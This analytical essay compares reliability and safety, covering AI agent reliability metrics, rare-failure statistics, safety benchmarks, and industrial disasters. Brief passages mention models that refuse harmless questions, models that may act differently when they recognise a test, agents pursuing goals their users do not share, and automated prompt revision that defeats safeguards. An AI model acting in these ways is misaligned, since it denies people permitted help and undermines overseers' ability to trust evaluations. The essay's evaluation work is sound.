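Coding agents can also have interaction accidents. Suppose one agent has instructions to delete backups more than thirty days old, and another has instructions to pause new backups while a database moves to a different server. The move takes five weeks, so the company is left with no backups, even though both agents followed their instructions exactly and would have passed if tested separately.

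Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because no model can be safe in isolation. This is right as a point about definitions, but it can make the model seem less important than it is. A programmer who reviews every change an agent makes can catch many of its mistakes. But if the agent can change a live system without review, there are few safeguards to prevent a mistake from causing a loss, and the system's safety depends mostly on how the model behaves.

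### Where safety engineers do count failures

Safety engineers set reliability targets, which seems to contradict Leveson. The main example is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. Rabanser and colleagues describe it as setting safety integrity levels, each with a target for the probability of dangerous failure, and stricter requirements where the consequences are worse. In aviation, the American regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

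The word "dangerous" matters because it excludes failures that put no one at risk. Suppose a kitchen boiler has a device that cuts off the gas when carbon monoxide builds up. If the device cuts off the gas for no reason, it has failed, but the owners only lose their hot water. If it leaves the gas on while carbon monoxide fills the room, they may die. A count of all failures would mostly reflect needless shutoffs, whereas a target for dangerous failures covers the cases where the device doesn't protect the owners.

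The claim that safety does not need reliability is too broad, as these targets show. Airliners can cope with unreliable forecasts because their instruments and pilots are dependable. The chemical reactor's relief valve lifted when it should have, which may well have stopped the vessel from bursting. But nobody can set a target for a safety function before identifying the hazard it controls. A target for the relief valve would not have revealed the problem with the alarm rule.

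The same point answers part of Dobbe's criticism of the International AI Safety Report. A method that stops a model from explaining how to make a bioweapon is a safety function, and it is reasonable to ask how reliably it works. But a system can still be unsafe even if the model refuses reliably.

Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher, thinks that critics of component reliability undervalue it. In *Component Reliability and System Safety* (2018), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, he points out that civil aviation has become steadily safer while relying on "rigorously-pursued component reliability". This is strong evidence that reliable parts help, but it cannot show that they are enough, because aviation's safety measures also include keeping aircraft apart and training crews for emergencies.

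Ladkin also objects to STAMP itself. Analysts who applied an early version to a German railway accident classified missing feedback between levels of the organisation as a cause. But the German railways had worked that way for 150 years with few accidents of that kind. Ladkin suspects that the model assumes one style of management and treats departures from it as defects. He adds that a careful analyst using Why-Because Analysis, a method he uses himself, could have reached every STAMP finding he has seen.

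The railway objection is serious because analysts using a model that requires feedback everywhere will find it missing in many organisations that never have an accident. Walkerton is a more convincing case because the missing reports there concerned the contamination that harmed people. The dispute is also more about STAMP than about the distinction between reliability and safety. Ladkin agrees that carefully developed systems mostly fail in their missions because their requirements do not match the conditions of use. A part may then meet its requirements perfectly and still contribute to the loss.

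### Measuring how agents fail

In a paper first released in February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University surveyed safety practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and divided the reliability of AI agents into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with changes such as a reworded request or a faulty tool. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, which they define narrowly, is whether its rule violations are rare and mild.

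Some of the twelve measures have surprising properties. To measure the consistency of results, the researchers ran each task five times. If p is the share of successful runs, the score for the task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds all five times or fails all five times. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The paper deliberately gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success because it separates reliability from ability, and a team can plan around a task that an agent always fails.

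The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One had 165 tasks that involved searching the web and handling files. The other simulated an airline's customer service desk. The researchers used only 26 of the airline benchmark's 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the other benchmark. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when someone simply reworded the instructions. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Yet the newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and most of their violations were mild or moderate.

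In these tests, agents became safer, in the paper's narrow sense, without becoming much more consistent. This supports Leveson's view that the two are different properties. The evidence is limited, because an AI model judged the violations and agents at a simulated airline desk have few opportunities to cause a catastrophe.

Their treatment of severity is more careful than a simple success rate. They weight a violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to whether its severity is low, medium or high, and use the worst violation in each task. The safety score is

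1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

They leave this score out of the overall reliability figure, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead.

But the safety score is also an average, so it can hide the same thing. Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation, such as a small breach of procedure, in 4% of its tasks. Its score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.99. Another agent commits a high-severity violation, such as exposing customers' private data, in 1% of its tasks. Its score is 1 − 0.01 × 1, which is also 0.99. The scale also has an upper limit, so even a disastrous violation can count for no more than four low-severity ones. A buyer who sees only the score can't tell the two agents apart, though the researchers also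 publish the number of violations at each level of severity, which would distinguish them.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that classical reliability requires a definition of failure, a known pattern of use and stated operating conditions. General-purpose agents have none of these, since they may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. The researchers therefore offer their measures as a practical first step, and warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. Khlaaf recommends defining the conditions in which an AI system should operate and assessing its hazards under those conditions. A company that did this for the two backup agents would at least have a reason to test them together.

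The distinction between reliability and safety therefore holds, but more narrowly than the slogan that they are different things implies. A function's reliability contributes to safety when the function controls a real hazard, but it can add to the danger when the function, like the missile software, keeps something going that should stop. Microsoft's safety score measures how reliably a model refuses openly harmful requests, which is a safety function worth measuring. A hospital that connects the model to its records also faces hazards that refusal does not control, and a better score is not evidence of safety from those hazards.

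## What can a test score say about rare failures?

Even when a test addresses a hazard, its score is usually an average, which can hide how severe the failures are. This happened with the two agents that both scored 0.99. If the hospital tries two models on the same 10,000 questions and each scores 99.9%, one may have given ten rude replies and the other ten fatal drug doses. The hospital can tell them apart in a few minutes by reading the twenty bad answers.

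But the hospital can read only the failures that happened during the test. If the rude model also recommends a fatal dose once in a million questions, that answer will almost certainly be missing from both the score and the list.

### How much a clean test proves

Let p be the chance that a model fails on any one use. If the tests are independent of each other, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on p, a statistician looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

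(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Language models receive billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At a billion uses a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean a million failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to one expected failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure.

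By the same arithmetic, a failure that occurs once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). A company that ran 10,000 fresh tests before each of fifty releases would have about a 60% chance of never seeing it. If customers used the product a billion times a day, they would encounter the failure about 1,000 times daily.

### Tests that differ from use

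The rule of three applies to real use only if the tests are a random sample of that use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly warned that the reliability of conventional software depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it in one environment from measurements in another.

Language models can be extremely sensitive to differences in wording. Angell and colleagues used an AI model to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models they were testing. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The researchers estimated that Phi-4, a small open model, would give a harmful answer about five times in a trillion. For the worst rewording, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, the estimate was 1.5 in a thousand, which is 300 million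 times higher. A test with only the original wording would have made the risk look negligible.

The mismatch between tests and real use can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model passes 12,000 tests, all of them harmful requests. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 failure in 4,000, but only for harmful requests. If one use in 10,000 is a harmful request, a billion daily uses include 100,000 of them, and the bound works out to at most 25 failures a day. Applying it to all billion uses would give 250,000. A company therefore needs to know what its users ask as well as how its model answers. It also needs the model to behave the same way in tests and in real use, which may not happen if the model can recognise a test.

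### Failures that cluster

The other assumption, independence, is also doubtful. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in total.

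The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%. A buyer who looked only at the single-try scores would have seen it trail the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by less than seven percentage points, when the gap on the stricter measure was more than 29 points.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have given sixteen correct answers in a row about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its actual score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

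When failures cluster, someone who knows where they occur can predict the model's behavior better, but a test that finds no failures is less informative. If a test set repeats a few kinds of question with small changes, 3,000 tests may provide little more information than 300 would. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is too low.

Different companies' models can also fail on the same questions. In one group of questions about space and position, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. A second model used to check the first may therefore miss its errors. Two models that each make one error in 1,000 answers would both be wrong only once in a million questions if their errors were independent, but much more often if the same questions were hard for both. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem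 in software, where programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

These percentages don't predict error rates in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. The tasks are harmless, and the strict measure counts every refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score by about four points. Refusing to count coffee mugs is clearly a fault, but the caution that causes a few such refusals might be worth having when a request is dangerous.

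### What the best safety grade allows

MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks, turns the rate of unsafe answers into a grade. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the association's safety benchmark. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards, including violent crime, suicide, defamation and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons keeps these prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. A panel of AI models checks whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules, and the score is the percentage of answers that do.

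A system earns the top grade, Excellent, if no more than 0.1% of its answers are violations. The other grades depend on how its violation rate compares with a reference rate taken from the two best-scoring small, openly available models. Very Good means at most half the reference rate, Good at most one and a half times the reference rate, and Fair at most three times. Anything worse is Poor. A system graded Good is therefore about as safe as the reference, whatever the reference rate is. MLCommons chose this approach so that expectations would rise as the available models improved.

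An Excellent grade allows twelve violations in the official test. A system that received a million similar requests a day could give 1,000 violating answers and still qualify for it. Like Microsoft's score, the overall grade also does not account for severity. Medical advice without a disclaimer, even if correct, counts as much as instructions for building a chemical weapon.

MLCommons partly solves this problem by also grading each hazard separately. Twelve violations among the 1,000 weapons prompts would be a rate of 1.2%, far above the 0.1% limit for an Excellent grade in that category. But a category has too few prompts to confirm a very low rate. By the rule of three, even a system with no violations in 1,000 prompts could have a true rate of 0.3%, three times that limit.

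Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade for people without technical training who have to answer questions such as "Should I release this system?" Those people may never look at the grades for each hazard. The paper suggests that future versions might rate answers on a scale instead of as violating or not, which would let the score reflect severity.

No system earned an Excellent in the first full version or in the ordinary safety test that accompanied MLCommons' later *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which tests how systems respond to people trying to get around their safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good under normal conditions, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack.

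The main MLCommons benchmark leaves out expert attackers and hazards that develop over a long conversation. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get unsafe answers much more often. In a pilot study for the project, software that repeatedly revised its prompts raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

MLCommons is open about most of this. While building an earlier version, its researchers listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) turned the list into a method for judging other benchmarks. The panel of AI models also tends to mark safe answers as unsafe, so the scores probably overstate the number of violations. These are good reasons to trust the benchmark as a measure of common failures, but its best grade does not rule out rare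 ones.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety benchmark may also mostly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability. A developer could therefore raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a more capable model, without any work specific to safety.

The improvement can still be real, since a model that knows more medicine will probably recommend fewer wrong doses. But in a table like Microsoft's, a safety column of this kind would mostly repeat the quality column. A buyer might count the two scores as separate reasons for confidence, even though both reflect the same ability.

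A more capable model can also get a lower safety score. When MLCommons tried out a test that combined pictures with text, some open models appeared "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the dangerous request. Their safety scores might fall if they became better at understanding pictures.

More recent evidence suggests that a general rise in capability does not improve every aspect of safety. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests of AI agents, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Stanford HAI reports recent studies in which training to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A single safety score could hide that trade-off too.

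### Why engineers cannot simply test for longer

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long it would take to confirm by testing that flight software was safe enough. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours before its first failure. The expected wait to see a failure would be about 1.1 million years when testing a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

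Fixing faults as they appear helps at first. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program failed on 98% of its inputs after programmers had removed one bug, but on only 0.08% after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and estimated that the program would meet the aviation target once 23 bugs were gone, but that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

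Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one helps less. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

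They also worked out what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of another t hours without one is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Anyone who wants to be confident about the next million hours therefore needs strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

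A developer might point to its record with earlier products. If n products built by the same method all met the target, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90%, which is encouraging for an ordinary product but inadequate for one whose failure could kill many people. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so evidence gathered before the repair may no longer apply. An AI company that retrains its model every few months has the same problem.

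According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

AI developers have one advantage over NASA's engineers. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall from 1.1 million years to about 1.3 years. A chatbot can answer test questions on thousands of machines at once, so the main limit on running three billion tests would be money rather than time.

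Judging the answers would then be difficult. If an automatic judge wrongly marked one safe answer in 1,000 as harmful, three billion tests would produce three million false alarms. A developer would have to sort through them to find the few real failures. The test questions would also still have to resemble what people ask after the release.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

An ordinary test records only whether a model gave a harmful answer. But a model that refused two prompts in a test might answer one of them harmfully once in 100 attempts and the other only once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure these probabilities and use the highest ones to forecast what will happen when a model receives many more prompts.

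Researchers found that if pₙ is the highest probability of harm expected among n prompts, −log₁₀ pₙ shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces harm once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ pₙ has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then produce harm about once in 60 attempts, even though a test of 1,000 prompts would probably have found nothing.

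The researchers fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, less than half as often as a simpler method that used the whole sample.

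A forecast within a factor of ten is often good enough for setting priorities, and much better than treating an unseen failure as impossible. But the average error on a logarithmic scale was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts were far off. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, though a model could give the same information in many other ways. The test prompts came from the same source as those in the simulated release, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model, which could make the true risk higher than the forecast.

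The method needs accurate estimates of very small probabilities, and estimating these by repeating the same request to a model takes many attempts. Angell and colleagues did this for 313 harmful requests and five small open models. When they took only each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. So two models with the same score on the first test had different risks of rare failures.

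To avoid needing so many attempts, the researchers alter a copy of the model to make it less safe and sample answers from the copy. They then correct for the change, a technique called importance sampling. If p(x) is the chance that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the chance that the altered copy does, the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated chance of harm from the original is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers got results similar to those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

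They also used estimates from 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. As in the work by Jones and colleagues, however, both groups of requests came from the same source. The technique also requires access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders would need the developer's help to use it on most commercial models.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with even rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, seven steps that each have a one in ten chance have a combined chance of one in ten million. It also proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which suits safety work. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026)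 adapts methods from statistical physics and chemistry to estimate rare events.

These techniques make rare failures much easier to measure, and a company could add them to its ordinary release tests. But Jones's and Angell's methods both require someone to define the harmful output first. They would have missed the two agents that left a company without backups, because neither agent produced anything a judge would have marked as harmful.

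## Have safety and quality records looked good before major accidents?

Few AI failures have been disastrous enough to show whether good scores hid the danger. Older industries have had many disasters, and official investigators have published the figures, audits and emails that managers saw beforehand. In two of the three cases below, the reassuring figures were injury rates, which do not measure product quality. They are relevant because managers used them as a convenient substitute for measuring a danger they could rarely observe, much as a buyer might use Microsoft's safety column. The third case, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, involved quality management directly.

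### BP Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. The liquid overflowed, reached an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it, and shot into the air. Its vapour exploded, killing 15 people in and around nearby trailers and injuring 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

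BP judged the refinery's safety mainly by its recordable injury rate, the yearly number of reportable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. In 2003 and 2004, this rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme, in which safety determined 10% of the bonus and cost targets determined 50%.

Before the explosion, the injury rate was a third of the industry average, and in July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting executive that it was their best ever. Yet three workers died at the refinery that year. The official American rate leaves out deaths, and BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

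Process safety, meanwhile, was getting worse. The term means preventing fires, explosions and releases in hazardous plants, as distinct from everyday injuries to workers. After the explosion, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel. The panel obtained figures showing that incidents in which material escaped from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the completion rate for process safety tasks fell from 95% to 79% over the same period. By the end of 2004, staff had completed only a third of the actions arising from investigations of earlier process safety incidents.

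The equipment had suffered from years of low spending. A 2002 BP review found that capital spending at the refinery had fallen by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco. BP's executives called for a 25% cut in costs in 1999 and another 25% cut for 2005, though the head of the refinery got a little under half of the second cut reversed. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but a significant part of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Managers knew before the fatal restart that the tower's level gauge was faulty, and they went ahead without repairing it.

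One ordinary measure did look bad before the accident. In 2004 a benchmarking firm ranked the refinery 79th out of 82 in the country for mechanical availability, which reflects how much time a plant loses to maintenance. A manager who cared only about reliability would have had good reason to investigate. But the firm also found that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, and managers set a goal of closing the 25% gap.

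The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting had damaged process safety and that the low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of it. The most direct evidence came from the executive responsible for health and safety in BP's refining business, who said that senior leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved. The improved rates therefore delayed action on a danger that others had already reported, which is the kind of effect a safety record must have to count as hiding a failure.

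The Baker Panel agreed with the Chemical Safety Board that improving injury rates had created a false sense of confidence. It thought BP had not always provided enough resources for safety, but it did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld them to save money. The panel was also instructed not to look for the causes of the explosion. The finding that budget cuts contributed to the disaster therefore rests mainly on the Board's work.

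### Why an injury rate misses explosions

Slips, falls and vehicle accidents usually hurt one worker at a time. Explosions result from problems such as leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and metal fatigue, and they can kill people who have done nothing unusual. The Baker Panel explained that preventing explosions depends on plant design, equipment inspection, working alarms, and staff who understand the process.

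At Texas City, managers said in 2001 that unsafe acts caused 90% of injuries, so they expanded a programme in which employees watched each other work and reported what they saw. In 2004 employees made 48,000 observations. The programme could help prevent falls and burns, but it did not usually examine safety systems or management decisions. An observer might notice a worker without gloves but would have no way of knowing that a gauge inside a tower was wrong.

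Injury rates also barely reflect the risk of rare explosions. Suppose a plant has 2,000 workers and 20 recordable injuries a year, a rate of 1 per 100 workers. An explosion that happens once in fifty years and injures 200 people adds an average of four injuries a year, but it adds none in 49 of those years. If managers halve the number of everyday injuries and double the chance of an explosion, the rate in any given year will almost certainly fall to 0.5.

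The American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, relied on similar figures and concentrated its inspections on places with high injury rates, which drew attention away from plants like Texas City. OSHA had a more thorough type of inspection for process safety, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that federal inspectors carried out no planned inspections of this type at any oil refinery between 1995 and the explosion.

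### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and the leak from the well became the largest offshore oil spill in American history. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement.

BP and Transocean had again paid most attention to injuries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) criticized BP for leaving process safety measures out of individual employees' performance plans, and Transocean for giving the prevention of major accidents too little weight in its bonuses.

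The companies usually measured safety by lost-time incidents, injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, and the rig had gone seven years without one. On the day of the explosion, four managers from BP and Transocean flew out to the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on this record. Workers at Texas City had also just been to a lunch celebrating their safety record before the accident there, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Transocean's figures looked good even after the disaster. Its 2011 proxy statement to shareholders acknowledged the deaths but called 2010 "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history".

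*BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary of the presidential inquiry by the British rail safety body RSSB, describes three barriers that could have held back the oil and gas: the cement at the bottom of the well, the heavy drilling mud above it, and the blowout preventer, a set of valves designed to seal the well in an emergency.

The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling describes how these barriers failed. The cement did not seal the well, and some of Halliburton's tests had already shown that the cement design was unstable. BP's plan then required the crew to replace much of the heavy mud with lighter seawater before installing any backup for the cement.

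First, the crew had to check the cement with a negative pressure test, which meant lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas flowed in. The results clearly showed a leak, but BP's supervisors accepted an implausible explanation from experienced members of the rig crew and treated the test as a success. The crew then missed further signs during the last hour, and by the time they activated the blowout preventer, gas had already passed it. Transocean had recently had a similar near miss elsewhere but had not shared the lessons with this crew.

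The chief counsel traced all the technical failures to poor management. Chemical Safety Board investigators concluded that the companies' safety measures did not focus enough on major accidents. Donald Winter, who led a separate inquiry for the National Academy of Engineering, told Insurance Journal that reducing lost time and making workers wear the right boots were important but "fundamentally different" from system safety.

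The injury record at Macondo did not reflect the danger, but the evidence that it misled anyone is weaker than at Texas City, where an executive gave the injury rate as a reason for not intervening. The problem at Macondo also developed faster. Engineers were changing their plans until the last minute, so a quarterly count of overdue inspections might not have revealed it. The pressure test measured the right thing at the right time, but it did not prevent the accident because people explained the result away. Better indicators would not have been enough without someone willing to stop work when the result was bad.

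### Columbia, 2003

About a minute after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit its left wing. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, superheated air entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA had a lot of information about foam. After each flight, technicians examined the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat, recorded the marks on them and made repairs. Managers also kept a formal list of in-flight anomalies, which were problems that staff had to deal with before the next launch.

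Shuttle flight records seemed to show that foam loss was only a nuisance. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 flights for which it had usable pictures. The shuttles had returned safely each time. By Columbia's last flight, NASA had completed 87 missions in a row since losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

That run of 87 flights without a loss was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. By the rule of three, it is still compatible with a 3.4% chance of disaster on each flight, or about 1 in 29. Even that figure assumes that every flight faced the same risk, but the pieces of foam differed in size and hit different places.

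The standard for judging foam had meanwhile loosened. The original specification did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle. After years of safe landings, managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem that technicians could fix before the next flight. In October 2002, a large piece came off the same part of the tank and hit one of the rocket boosters. Managers decided not to list it as an in-flight anomaly. They asked for an analysis instead, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's launch.

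While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who suspected serious damage asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The board observed that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. Safety staff attended the important meetings but were largely passive.

The board also examined NASA's use of ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management systems. It thought the standard's principles were sound but better suited to manufacturing and other repetitive work. An airline mechanic may perform the same procedure dozens of times a week, whereas a shuttle technician might perform it three or four times a year. The board advised the Kennedy Space Center to work out which parts of the standard applied to the shuttle, which the board regarded as an experimental vehicle.

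The board did not say that ISO 9001 caused the accident, and one part of quality thinking, Crosby's standard of zero defects, might even have prevented it. The foam violated a written specification on flight after flight, which Crosby could hardly have accepted as normal. People had stopped enforcing the specification because violating it had never yet destroyed a shuttle. In the reactor accident in England, by contrast, the parts all worked as specified.

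NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their money, and the agency's head of safety could set policy but had little power to carry it out. The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for costs or schedules, to control the shuttle's technical requirements and any exceptions to them. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, had described a similar problem in 1986. It wrote of a "silent safety program" after hearing many hours of testimony in which nobody mentioned NASA's safety staff.

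### How one figure displaces another

In all three cases, the organizations relied on figures they could collect often and cheaply, and were rewarded for, instead of ones that were rare and expensive to get. BP and Transocean could count injuries every month. NASA could count successful flights, and each one helped it keep to its schedule. Finding out whether a pipe was about to burst, whether cement had sealed a well or whether foam could break a wing required inspections, delays or research, and acting on the results was likely to be expensive.

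There is some evidence from Texas City that rewards mattered. Until 2003, the bonus formula included the completion of process safety tasks. The process safety manager said the completion rate had fallen since BP removed them from the formula. The timing is consistent with a link, but budgets and managers were changing at the same time, so the bonus change may not explain the whole fall.

Managers also had little time to see the benefits of prevention. In a report completed two months before the explosion, safety consultants wrote that individual injuries "counted" for or against managers during their own time in charge, whereas the results of neglected equipment might appear under a later manager. The refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997, so each could expect to be there for the next injury figures but to leave before a rare explosion happened.

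Figures became less informative as they went up through the company. BP's staff combined refineries' results, which made trends at any one refinery harder to see. A report on 2004 to BP's chief executive described real improvements in safety across the refining business without mentioning Texas City's three major incidents and three deaths. The recorded injury rate may also have been too low, since a refinery plan from March 2005 warned that people were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences.

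After three incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, BP acknowledged that statistics on days away from work could "provide a false sense of security", yet it continued to rely on them. It also tracked leaks and overdue inspections at its American refineries before 2005, but the Baker Panel found that it did not use these figures to improve performance.

### Hindsight and selection

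A serious objection to generalizing from these cases is that investigators study accidents because they happened, and search old files knowing which warnings turned out to matter. Plenty of companies with low injury rates never have a disaster, so nobody investigates them in the same detail.

Industry data support the objection, because good injury records were common. Oil & Gas Journal reported an industry survey of 246 American refineries and petrochemical plants for 2004, the year before the Texas City explosion. That year, 138 facilities (56%) recorded no lost-workday incidents, and 36 recorded no reportable injuries. Almost none of these facilities went on to have an explosion like the one at Texas City.

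To see what such a record is worth, let G be a good record and D a coming disaster. The record should change our estimate of the odds of a disaster by the ratio

P(G | D) / P(G | no D)

A good record is evidence of lower accident risk if the ratio is below 1, evidence of higher risk if it is above 1, and not evidence either way if it is 1. The survey suggests the denominator is about 56% if a year without lost workdays counts as a good record. To find the numerator, a researcher would need the earlier records of every plant that had a major accident, not just the famous ones. If about 56% of those plants also had good records, the ratio would be 1.

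A few striking cases can therefore show that a good injury record does not rule out a disaster, but not that it makes one more likely. Holmstrom of the Chemical Safety Board also made the first point at a workshop described in the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine's *The Human Factors of Process Safety and Worker Empowerment* (2018). That point is enough to support the claim that good records hide serious dangers if there is also evidence that people relied on the records when making decisions. The executive's statement provides that evidence for Texas City.

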